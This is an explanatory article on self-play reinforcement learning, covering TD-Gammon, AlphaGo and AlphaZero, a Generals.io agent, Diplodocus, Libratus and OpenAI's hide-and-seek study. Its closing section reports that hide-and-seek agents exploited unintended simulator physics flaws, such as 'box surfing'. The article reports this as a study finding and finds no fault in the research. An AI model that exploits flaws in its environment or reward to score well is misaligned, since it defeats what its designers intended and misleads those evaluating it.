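# How agents trained by self-play in simulation behave

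## What self-play in a simulator is

Self-play is a method of training a computer program by having it compete, or sometimes cooperate, with copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error instead of by studying correct answers. The training usually takes place in a simulator, software that tracks the state of a game or physical scene and computes the result of each action. Self-play has produced programs that play backgammon, Go and chess at or above the level of the best humans, and researchers have since applied it to video games, driving and air combat.

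### The training loop

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that an agent uses to choose an action from what it observes. The agent is trained to maximise a number called the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The network contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and learning means changing them.

In a two-player board game, the simulator sets up a position and passes it to the policy, a neural network, as an observation. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the simulator picks a move at random according to those probabilities. The same network then chooses the other side's move. When one side wins, the simulator assigns the rewards. The learning algorithm then changes the network's weights so that moves that led to better results than expected become more likely and moves that led to worse results become less likely. The updated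 network plays against itself in the next game, so the agent always has an opponent of its own strength, and nobody has to supply a teacher.

Working out which moves deserve credit is difficult because a game may last hundreds of moves and yield a single number at the end. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, dealt with this by having the network predict the game's outcome at every position. Training moves each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. A win or loss thus comes to affect the predictions for the earlier positions that led to it.

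AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that the company DeepMind published in October 2017, adds a search to the loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with two outputs for each position: a list of move probabilities **p**, and an estimate *v* of who will win. Before each move the program uses the network to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search yields its own list of probabilities, **π**, which is usually a better guide than **p**. Once the game has ended with a result *z* of +1 or −1, training adjusts the weights θ to make this quantity small:

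$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. The logarithm term is smallest when the network's immediate move probabilities match those from the search, and the term with the constant *c* keeps the weights from growing large. The next search starts from better first guesses, so it tends to find better moves again.

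### From TD-Gammon to AlphaZero

Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, was the early success that made people take self-play seriously. One network, starting from random weights, scored every legal move for both sides. Its first games were poor and lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game. Within a few thousand games, the network learned elementary tactics such as hitting exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board matched Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games.

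Tesauro gave the stronger versions of TD-Gammon hand-made descriptions of features that experts care about, but still no human games. By 1993, with these features and after 1.5 million games of self-play, TD-Gammon lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

It also changed how people open the game. With a roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had for some thirty years moved a piece from their 6 point to their 5 point, a play called slotting, which risks a hit for the chance of a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured splitting the two rearmost pieces instead. Robertie published the analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split in tournaments, and by 1995, Tesauro reported, slotting had virtually disappeared there. (It came back for the 2-1 roll about a decade later, so the verdict was not final on every point.)

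Tesauro gave the dice part of the credit, because they force the game into varied positions that the players might not have chosen. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play could explore a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results" against itself. Earlier work on checkers and Go had run into this problem. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero's designers added noise to the search and had the program choose the first 30 moves of each training game partly by chance.

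Starting from random play, AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games in about three days and then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Two months later the same company generalised the method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a single program design that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately from the rules alone and played each at a superhuman level within 24 hours. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program. Training was this fast in large part because 5,000 specialised processors were generating the games.

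### Which copies to play against

An agent that plays against itself can face its latest version or an earlier one. The simplest choice is to use only the latest. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls this naive self-play and describes it as the oldest form. AlphaZero works this way, with one continually updated network playing both sides. AlphaGo Zero instead generated training games with the best version so far, and replaced it only when a new version won more than 55% of 400 test games against it.

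An agent that trains only against its latest copy can forget how to beat earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that learns to beat its own rock will switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock, without ever learning to play well. The usual remedy is to train against a pool of past copies. For the original AlphaGo, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, matched the current policy against randomly chosen earlier versions to avoid overfitting to the current one. As *TStarBot-X* (2020) explains, sampling opponents from the agent's history approximates fictitious play, an old procedure in which each player keeps looking for the best reply to everything the other has done so far.

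A league goes further and stores varied opponents, some of which are trained for a different purpose from the main agent. The best-known example is the league used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. It contained main agents, trained to play well in general, and "exploiters", trained to find weaknesses in the others. Exploiters can uncover new mistakes, whereas past copies can only expose mistakes the agent has made before. A league requires much more training, and researchers disagree about how often the benefit justifies it.

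### The Generals.io agent

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) is the clearest recent case for the low-compute option, in which an agent always plays against its current copy. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players move armies simultaneously across a grid, see only the cells near their own territory, and try to capture the opposing general. The team trained a network of about 15 million weights for seven days on four graphics processors, without any human games. The only reward was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser at the end of each game, which lasted about 730 turns on average. The agent reached the top of the game's public ladder.

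The learning step used proximal policy optimisation, a standard method. After each batch of games, it raises the probability of actions that turned out better than predicted, but limits how much one update can change the policy. A small bonus for randomness discourages the policy from narrowing to a few strategies too early. To save time, the final agent learned only from the quarter of moves in each batch whose results differed most from the prediction, because many moves come from games that are already decided.

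Plain self-play was still not enough at the start, because a random policy almost never reaches an enemy general 17 or more steps away, and without a win the agent has nothing to learn from. So training began with the generals two to six cells apart, and the distance increased in five stages. The agent moved up a stage whenever it beat a randomly moving opponent in at least 60% of test games.

The published agent also differs slightly from the latest copy, because its weights are a running average over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. From 4,000 rounds on, this average beat the latest copy in every comparison. Straka and colleagues suspect that it retains skills against opponents that the latest copy no longer meets. If so, averaging provides some of the benefit of a pool with almost no extra computation.

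Two of the same researchers had built an earlier Generals.io agent using human replays, several co-trained models and extra rewards for gaining army and land. They reported that without those rewards, self-play drifted into overly aggressive, exploitable play. In the 2026 experiments, the extra rewards still gave a clear lead after a day of training, but the lead had shrunk by the second day, and the final agent trained on roughly ten times as many turns of play as those test runs. More compute seems to have replaced some of these additions. This evidence comes from one fairly light game, so it doesn't settle whether AlphaStar could have done without its league.

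### Why train in a simulator

Speed is the most obvious reason to use a simulator. In the browser, a turn of Generals.io takes half a second. Straka and colleagues measured their simulator running 42.8 million turns a second on a single processor, with random moves. Training is far slower because the network has to choose every move and then learn from it, but the agent they deployed still trained on about 40 billion turns, which would have taken some 630 years at the browser game's pace.

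Because simulated experience is easy to generate, experiments are easier to run too. The same team was able to do more than two dozen further training runs to find out which ingredients mattered. In 1995, Tesauro had made the related point that a simulated game supplies as much experience as training requires, while someone training a program to trade in a financial market might have only a fixed stock of past prices.

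Training in a simulator is also safer. Every new policy begins by acting more or less at random, which is harmless in backgammon but would cause a crash in a real car or aircraft. After a simulated crash, researchers only have to restart the simulation.

All of this assumes that the simulator is accurate, which people can check for a game with exact rules. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games through their simulator and found that every cell of the board matched the real game on every turn. No simulator of tyres, air or other drivers is nearly that accurate.

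### Two things that are not the same

An agent can also learn alone in a simulator. Programs that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error used reinforcement learning, but they had no learning opponent, and the game stayed the same throughout training. The learning algorithm may be the same in self-play, since an opponent is part of the agent's surroundings, but the opponent changes with every update. This difference matters for explaining odd behaviour, because an agent training alone can discover a flaw in the simulator's physics but cannot develop habits that work only against its own copies.

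An agent trained by self-play may also have learned from human data. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 did both. Silver and colleagues described how the version just before it was trained. Its policy network first learned to predict human moves in 30 million positions from an online Go server, and was right 57% of the time. Self-play then improved the network, which won more than 80% of its games against the purely imitative one. Even so, the program's search worked better when the imitative network suggested moves, presumably because people consider a more diverse range of moves than a policy tuned to find the single best one.

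DeepMind later ran a nearly direct comparison. AlphaGo Master shared AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and used hand-made features. It beat top professionals 60–0 online, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Those 11 wins suggest that human data had not severely weakened it, and AlphaGo Zero's advantage may have come partly from its 40 days of training as well as from starting from scratch.

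### Nash equilibrium and exploitability

An agent that beats all its earlier copies may still have a hole in its game, so researchers need a standard that does not depend on who the opponents happened to be. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write σ\* for the whole set, σ\*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player *i*, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s average payoff. Then σ\* is an equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σᵢ,

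$$u_i(\sigma^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma^*_{-i})$$

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each option a third of the time. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees the best result available against an opponent who always replies perfectly. An equilibrium player does not try to exploit a weak opponent, however, and the guarantee does not hold with more than two players or when interests are partly shared, as they are among drivers on a road.

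Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this. It is how much a best-responding opponent can take from the policy beyond what equilibrium play would concede. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) writes it, for player 1's strategy σ₁, as

$$\epsilon_1(\sigma_1) = b_2(\sigma_1) - v_2^*$$

where *b*₂(σ₁) is the most that player 2 can earn on average against σ₁, and *v*₂\* is what player 2 earns at equilibrium. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who always answers with paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 points. The equilibrium value is zero, so the exploitability is 0.25. Against its own copy the same policy breaks even, and its score there gives no hint of the problem.

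Exact figures are available only for small games. *NashPG* (2025) computes them for two toy versions of poker by working through every situation that can arise. For larger games, it freezes the policy and trains a new opponent to beat it. This opponent is an adversarial policy, which means it is trained to beat one fixed agent rather than to play well in general. The amount it wins is only a minimum, because a stronger opponent might win more. If it wins nothing, the policy may be sound or the search may have been too weak.

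## Why self-play finds strategies that people do not use

Agents trained by self-play depart from human practice for several reasons. Training may maximise something other than what people want from a game. It also makes the agent try moves that human teachers discourage, and the reward usually doesn't include how an odd move would affect a player's reputation. The best-documented cases come from Go, poker and the board game Diplomacy. Each case probably had more than one cause, and the published accounts do not separate the effects of each.

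### Winning more often, not by more

Go is scored in points, but a win by one point is as good as a win by fifty. The margin did not affect how AlphaGo chose its moves. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) describes how it narrowed its options to a promising few and then picked the one most likely to win.

Suppose such a program has two moves available late in a game. Move A wins 90% of the time, by one point. Move B wins 80% of the time, by twenty points. Suppose also that every loss is by a single point. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average rewards are

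$$\text{A: } 0.9(1) + 0.1(-1) = 0.8 \qquad \text{B: } 0.8(1) + 0.2(-1) = 0.6$$

while the average margins, in points, are

$$\text{A: } 0.9(1) + 0.1(-1) = 0.8 \qquad \text{B: } 0.8(20) + 0.2(-1) = 15.8$$

The program plays A. Many people would play B, because a lead of twenty points leaves room for a miscount or a later blunder. That is a sensible habit for anyone who can't reliably tell a 90% position from an 80% one. The program has less need of it, since its estimate comes from how games between its own copies ended, and so already allows for the mistakes those copies make. (It doesn't allow for mistakes that only a different kind of opponent would provoke.)

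An agent with this reward gains nothing by keeping spare points once it is ahead, so it can look careless while playing well by that measure. If its designers had rewarded the margin of victory instead, the same training method would have favoured B.

### Average score and human caution

The difference in Diplomacy is how much risk a player will accept, while in Go it is between two ways of counting a win. In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres, which allow them to maintain armies and fleets. The first player to control 18 centres wins. Players reveal their orders simultaneously, and because one player's unit can support another's, it is very hard to get far without allies.

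*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, an agent trained to play the version of Diplomacy in which players may not talk and must infer each other's intentions from their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes the recollections of Markus Zijlstra, an expert who played against Diplodocus. Zijlstra is not a complete outsider, because he also helped Meta, which built Diplodocus, to develop a related agent called Cicero.

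People usually play Germany with armies, but Diplodocus built mostly fleets early in the game and sent them to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are of little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking the weak western border. Zijlstra calls the plan "something of an all-or-nothing strategy" and says it was extremely effective. Most French players had a chance to attack but didn't, because they did not see a Germany with mostly fleets as a threat.

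Diplodocus also gave up territory that experienced players would sacrifice almost anything to defend. A power can build new units only in its home centres. In one game that Zijlstra remembers, Diplodocus was playing England and abandoned its entire homeland, which left it unable to build. It pushed into areas easier to defend, later attacked back into England, and finished in an extremely strong position.

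The scoring system gives an agent some reason to gamble like this. When a game ends without an outright winner, player *i*, who owns *C*ᵢ centres, scores

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Because the scoring squares each player's number of centres, one large result is worth more than two middling ones. Suppose two other players survive and split the remaining centres equally. A player who always finishes with 8 centres scores 64/(64 + 169 + 169), or about 16%. A player who finishes with 16 centres half the time and none the other half also averages 8 centres, but scores 61% in the games with 16 and so averages about 31%. An agent trained to raise its average score will therefore accept gambles that look reckless to a player trying to survive, though nobody has shown that this explains the abandoned homeland.

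Zijlstra has copied part of this. When under attack, he now heads for "safe areas", mainly Scandinavia and Iberia, instead of protecting his home centres first, and he looks early for alliances that will help him get there. He says this helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament. He still doesn't play the full German opening, which commits everything to one alliance before the other player has shown any interest. He says experienced players learn to wait, find out who is friendly and then move alongside that person, which makes their results more consistent. He suspects that he and other experts would raise their average by adopting the opening, but he says, "I hate the idea that I could be throwing away a game" in which he would otherwise do very well.

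Dharna and colleagues draw a general contrast from this case: reinforcement learning favours whatever has the highest average reward, while people give extra weight to the worst outcome. The human preference is reasonable, because a person who plays a few tournaments a year has to live with each result, whereas training averages over an enormous number of games. If Zijlstra wants consistency, the full opening may be the worse strategy for him even if it is the better one for Diplodocus.

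### How an agent trained on human games surprised experts

Diplodocus did not learn Diplomacy from nothing. Its designers first trained a network to imitate people, and then used human-regularised self-play, which is self-play with an added penalty for departing from a model of human behaviour. Each player in the training games tries to maximise

$$\tilde{u}_i = u_i - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

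Here *u*ᵢ is the expected score, πᵢ is the agent's policy and τᵢ is the policy that imitates human play. The term *D*ₖₗ measures how far πᵢ departs from τᵢ, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing.

The penalty for departing from human play is very small for most of the game. When choosing its own moves, Diplodocus used λ = 0.01 on the first turn, so that its openings would be varied and fairly human, and λ = 0.0001 after that. Suppose the human model gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000. For a policy that always takes this action, *D*ₖₗ is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. If scores run from 0 to 1, the action must then raise the score by about 0.07 on the first turn to outweigh the penalty, but by only about 0.0007 later. A German player decides whether to build fleets or armies after the first turn, when the human model has almost no influence on the agent's choices.

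The human data also mattered because Diplodocus trained with simulated players with a range of λ values, some of whom stayed close to human habits. It therefore learned which unusual plans work when the other players behave roughly like people. DORA, an agent that learned from self-play without any human games, also played strangely (one expert called its opening as Russia "bonkers"), but it did badly with people.

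### Moves that human teaching rules out

In Go, a shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. Go players learn as children, as a rule of thumb, to play it on the third or fourth line from the edge. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, AlphaGo played one on the fifth line. It was the 37th move of the game, and "Move 37" has since become shorthand for a surprising discovery by a machine.

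David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers, was in Seoul for the match. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, he recalls that the move shocked Go players so much that they wondered whether the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, who had also worked on the program, was watching in DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker was explaining the games to colleagues. Baker paused, taken aback, then tried to work out the reason for the move and said he wouldn't expect to see it in a human game. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. Lanctot says he only grasped how unexpected the move was when he saw the public reaction, which included printed T-shirts.

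Silver calls the move brilliant and says it ended up winning the game. Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place. Both men are describing their own company's success after the fact. Lanctot's account is useful because it shows that, at the time, people who had built the program could not tell whether the move was good, even with a strong player to guide them.

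Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a person playing AlphaGo's Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo's search used a network trained on human games to suggest moves, so a move that people almost never play started with a low ranking. The search could still raise that ranking because the program also judged positions by predicting who would win, which it had learned to do from self-play games.

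However, people also find moves that people hardly ever play, so a move's rarity alone proves little. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google also gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he went on to win.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. Human players study joseki, standard corner sequences refined over generations. Silver says that over 40 days of training, the program discovered all the joseki that people played, and later began to drop some of them in favour of sequences that people did not know. His example is a joseki that begins with a knight's move pincer, an attack on a corner stone from the side. AlphaGo Zero played it for a time and then replaced it.

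Silver explains this as an accumulation of very small discoveries. The program tries a variation, keeps it if it does better against the current version, and then tries to improve on it. No teacher rules out any line as bad. A person who has learned a joseki from a book has little reason to spend months testing alternatives, and could play only a tiny fraction of the necessary games.

AlphaGo Zero found the pincer joseki, used it and then gave it up, which suggests that something else did better against its copies. If it had never played the joseki, it might simply have failed to find it. The change doesn't prove that the joseki was more than slightly worse.

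Some rules that people follow protect against dangers that a simulator leaves out. For instance, agents in simulated dogfights have taken high-angle gunshots that risk a collision, which is far more serious in a real aircraft than in a simulation. In Go, only the rules and the final count matter, so advice against a move is justified only if the move leads to worse results.

### Libratus and very large bets

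Poker offers the clearest explanation of why people had dismissed a strategy that turned out to be good. Libratus is a program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet as many of their chips as they like. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days in January 2017. It won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. The big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets, was $100, so Libratus won $14.70 a hand, or about $1.8 million in chips overall. A margin that large would be very unlikely by luck alone (p = 0.0002).

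People typically bet between half the pot and the whole pot. Libratus bet anything from a tenth of the pot to twenty times the pot, according to Sandholm and Brown (2017) in *Science AMA Series*. Brown explains, in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that many weak players go all in for no good reason, so strong players came to associate very large bets with bad play and ignored them as an option for a long time.

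The weak players' mistake was in the mixture of hands, not in the size of the bet. A simplified model of the last betting round shows why. The bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, the opponent holds something in between, and the bettor stakes *b* times the pot. To call, the opponent risks *b* in order to win 1 + *b*, and so breaks even if bluffs make up this share of the bets:

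$$\frac{b}{1+2b}$$

With more bluffs than that, the opponent profits by always calling. With fewer, the opponent can safely fold. At exactly this share, calling and folding are equally good, and on average the bettor gains one whole pot for every bet made. Suppose the bettor has the unbeatable hand 20% of the time:

| Size of bet | Share of bets that are bluffs | Average gain, as a share of the pot |
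|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 27% |
| The pot | 33% | 30% |
| Twenty times the pot | 49% | 39% |

A larger bet allows more bluffs and earns more, provided that the player keeps the right proportion of bluffs to strong hands. A player who bets all their chips with too many poor hands loses heavily to anyone who calls. Onlookers would conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that huge bets are bad. Real poker is far more complicated than this model, because players rarely know that their hand is unbeatable and there may be more cards to come.

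Brown remembers poker professionals with the second-best possible hand taking five minutes to decide whether to call. In the model, that hesitation makes sense because the right mixture of strong hands and bluffs leaves the opponent with no clearly better choice.

#### How Libratus found the overbet

Dharna and colleagues describe Libratus as neural-network-based, which is a mistake. The original paper describes a different method, and Brown confirms, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Noam Brown* episode, that the program used no neural networks at all. Its basic strategy came from Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation. This is a form of self-play that keeps a running number, called regret, for each action in each situation. In every simulated hand, one side works out what its various actions would have earned, and updates each regret by

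$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - \sum_{a'} \sigma(a')\,v(a')$$

Here *v*(*a*) is what action *a* earned, and the sum is the average over all actions, weighted by σ, the probability of choosing each one. The program then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

Suppose a poker program gives equal probability to checking (betting nothing), betting the pot and betting ten times the pot, and that these earn $40, $60 and $110. The average is $70, so their regrets change by −$30, −$10 and +$40. In later hands, the program makes the very large bet more often. The copy it plays against then learns to call with better-chosen hands, which lowers the value of the bet, and the average strategy moves towards a balance. To save time, Brown and Sandholm's version often skips actions whose regret has become very negative, but regret depends only on how an action does in simulation, not on what players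 think of it.

There are too many possible bets for the program to examine them all, so the designers gave it a limited set, based mostly on the sizes that earlier poker programs commonly used. Brown recalls adding a last-minute option to bet ten times the pot. The designers did not expect the program to use it, and when it did, they wondered whether something was wrong. Self-play can find a good use for a neglected action only if the program is allowed to try it.

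Some of Libratus's play may also have been too hard for people to carry out. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold* quotes Dong Kim, the most successful of the four professionals, as saying that people usually have one or two bet sizes for a situation, while Libratus mixed perhaps 10 or 15. He thought it would be "way too complicated for a human" to do this correctly. A player who cannot balance so many sizes may be right to use fewer.

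#### Cautious about opponents, indifferent to luck

Sandholm and Brown say that Libratus seemed more passive than people in some situations and far more aggressive in others. They describe it as risk-neutral, meaning that it played to win the most chips on average, however large the swings. Brown points out on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people become more careful when the sum at stake would affect their lives. But Libratus also aimed for a Nash equilibrium, which protects against the most dangerous opponent possible. It did not try to find and exploit the professionals' errors, because doing so would have made it exploitable in turn.

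Diplodocus had less of this protection, because the equilibrium guarantee does not extend to seven-player games and the naval strategy for Germany relied on France not attacking.

### Reputation and custom

Someone who plays a strange move and loses may look foolish. Brown notes in the same podcast that many professional poker players earn money from sponsorship and having a personality, as well as from the games. If overbets are seen as the mark of a beginner, a professional who experiments with them risks their reputation as well as their chips. An agent's reward usually depends only on the result of the game, so it doesn't have this reason to avoid strange moves.

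This cause is harder to demonstrate than the others because the evidence comes from players' and developers' recollections. The overbet fits it well, as does the fifth-line shoulder hit, which broke a custom that players learn when they are young. But people also believed that both moves were bad, so we don't know how many would have tried them if embarrassment had been the only deterrent.

In Diplomacy, the effect on other players is easier to see. Zijlstra describes playing Austria against Diplodocus as Italy. Early on, Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which served no tactical purpose and seemed to be an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Among people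 who meet regularly, someone who does this will find it hard to get an ally next time, but Diplodocus played its tournament games anonymously, and its reward ended with each game.

An agent does benefit from a good reputation if its reputation affects the result of the current game. Meta's Cicero played the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers kept its messages consistent with its plans. Zijlstra explains that this was strategic, since other players trust a liar less on later turns. When an honest message would have hurt its position, Cicero often sent none, and sometimes apologised on the next turn for not seeing the other player's message in time. Players usually forgave this, but the excuse worked less well a second time with the same person.

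### What self-play rediscovers

The surprising moves attract attention partly because much of what these agents learn is familiar. TD-Gammon learned ordinary backgammon tactics before it departed from an accepted opening. If Silver's recollection is right, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered all the human corner sequences before it discarded any.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes another example in Go. The developers of KataGo, an open-source program that learns by self-play, gave it about a week of additional training on a very hard problem that people had already studied at length. It kept rediscovering known human variations and switching between them. The developers call this a limited, anecdotal observation, but it shows that a program may abandon a line in training and later return to it, so a joseki that AlphaGo Zero dropped on one day of training was not necessarily refuted.

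Simpler games show the same pattern. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose over many rounds whether to cooperate or betray each other. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained independently kept betraying each other. Agents trained with LOLA, a method that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its opponent learns, arrived at tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and betrays only an opponent who has betrayed them. Game theorists had known this strategy for decades. A successor method, M-FOS, found a form of extortion, in which a player gets a disproportionate share of the gains. Theorists had described it only about a decade earlier. If the experiment had come first, people would now cite extortion as a machine's discovery, so whether a strategy counts as new depends partly on whether people described it first.

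People can also recognise their own style in a machine's play. Google DeepMind (2018) reports that Matthew Sadler, a chess grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games and found its style unlike that of any traditional chess engine. On the same page, the former world champion Garry Kasparov is pleased that it has a dynamic style "much like my own". AlphaZero's style was new compared with earlier programs, but it was in part one that some people already favoured, combined with much better calculation.

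These rediscoveries give some reason to trust self-play. When an agent that has seen no human games reaches the same conclusions as centuries of players, both have probably found something true about the game. The rediscoveries also make the agent's departures from human play more interesting, because an agent that agrees with experts on most points is less likely to be simply mistaken on the rest.

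### How to tell whether a strategy is better

When a program wins after making a surprising move, the move may have caused the win, made no difference, or even been a mistake that the program's other strengths outweighed. AlphaGo won the game in which it played Move 37, but a single game is not enough evidence to separate the effect of that move from the effects of a hundred others.

Expert opinion is a limited guide to whether an unusual strategy is good. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three Diplomacy experts to judge their agents without knowing which was which. One called the version named Diplodocus-Low "exceptional". Another thought it very weak and complained that it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures". The third said that some of its plays were stronger than a person's and that no one would expect them from a person. Each expert saw a different set of games, seven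 per agent, which may explain some of the disagreement. But experts also judge a strange move by the standards it departs from, so they may easily condemn a good one or be impressed by a bad one that happened to work.

Results against people are more informative. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, each with a standard error of 4 percentage points. An even share among seven players is about 14%. The best-rated human averaged 25% over 13 games, and Bakhtin and colleagues say the results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people. DORA, the agent trained without human games, played at least as oddly as Diplodocus but averaged 13%, so by this measure its odd play was not strong.

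Scores of this kind still measure the whole agent. To test one strategy, researchers would have to remove it and leave everything else in place. They could bar a program from overbetting and play it against the same opponents, or start many games from the old corner sequence and many from the new one. Brown and Sandholm ran a similar test by limiting Libratus to the bet sizes available to Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier poker program. Libratus beat that program by 59 thousandths of a big blind per hand with the limit and by 63 thousandths with its own full range of bets. The margin of error on each figure was 28 thousandths, so the extra sizes made no detectable difference. The test reveals little about how overbets affect people, because Baby Tartanian8 may have had large bets available too and, as a program, could not be unnerved by them. It does show that the overbets people remember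 need not be what made Libratus strong.

A strategy should also hold up once opponents understand it. In Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), Brown says the poker work aimed for an equilibrium that would remain unbeatable "even if the other players knew our policy". The match came fairly close to testing this. Every evening the professionals received a record of all the cards Libratus had held, and they compared notes and worked as a team to find its weaknesses, but they still lost. Libratus was also changing, because each night it computed better responses to some of the bet sizes they had used most. The full game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, too many for anyone to calculate how exploitable the strategy was, so the evidence is limited to four very good players failing to find a weakness in 20 days.

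By this standard, the case for Germany's naval opening is weaker than the case for the overbet. A well-balanced overbet works even when the opponent knows exactly what the bettor is doing, whereas the German opening worked because most French players misjudged it. Against those players it was probably better than the usual opening, just as a hiding place can be good against seekers who haven't learned to look there, but it might lose that advantage once France learns to attack.

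## How learning opponents drive each other's strategies

In self-play, an agent's opponents keep learning, whereas human players might not learn to answer a strategy such as Diplodocus's naval opening. When one side finds a strategy that works, the other has to solve a new problem, and its solution becomes the next problem for the first. The resulting sequence of problems is called an autocurriculum. The problems may or may not get steadily harder.

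*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "autocurricula" and explained it with a one-player version of Go. A player alone at the board tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing left to learn. When a second player starts placing white stones, the same board offers enough problems to have occupied people for thousands of years.

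### Hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration is a simulated game of hide-and-seek described in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company OpenAI. Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a space with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab nearby objects and lock objects in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. One network controls every agent on both teams, but each agent acts only on its own observations.

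A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns any reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each later step, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Agents also receive a penalty of −10 for straying too far from the play area. There is no other reward, so an agent gains nothing directly by touching a box or a ramp.

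Six stages of strategy appeared during training:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build a shelter from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
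| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter | After stage 5 |

Each strategy became worth learning only because of the one before it. A ramp is of little use to a seeker while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders can seal themselves in, the seekers lose a point at each of the 144 scoring steps unless they find a way over the wall. A seeker that happens to climb a ramp then earns much more reward than usual, and the learning algorithm makes that behaviour more likely.

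#### Riding on boxes

Baker and colleagues expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the hiders had apparently taken away the seekers' only tool. But the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could grip the box and move it along with itself. The researchers call this box surfing. They had not intended it, and a real person standing on a crate could not do it.

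In the sixth stage, the hiders responded by locking every box, which was worth the time only because seekers could ride the boxes. This looked like ordinary caution and used no flaw in the physics, but it was a response to seekers who did use one. A single oversight in the simulator therefore shaped the behaviour of both teams.

In other exploits, some hiders ran away from the play area while shielding themselves with boxes, and agents took advantage of small inaccuracies in the physics engine. OpenAI says in its summary of the project that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies, and that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment. Such errors are a general problem for agents that have to work outside their simulator.

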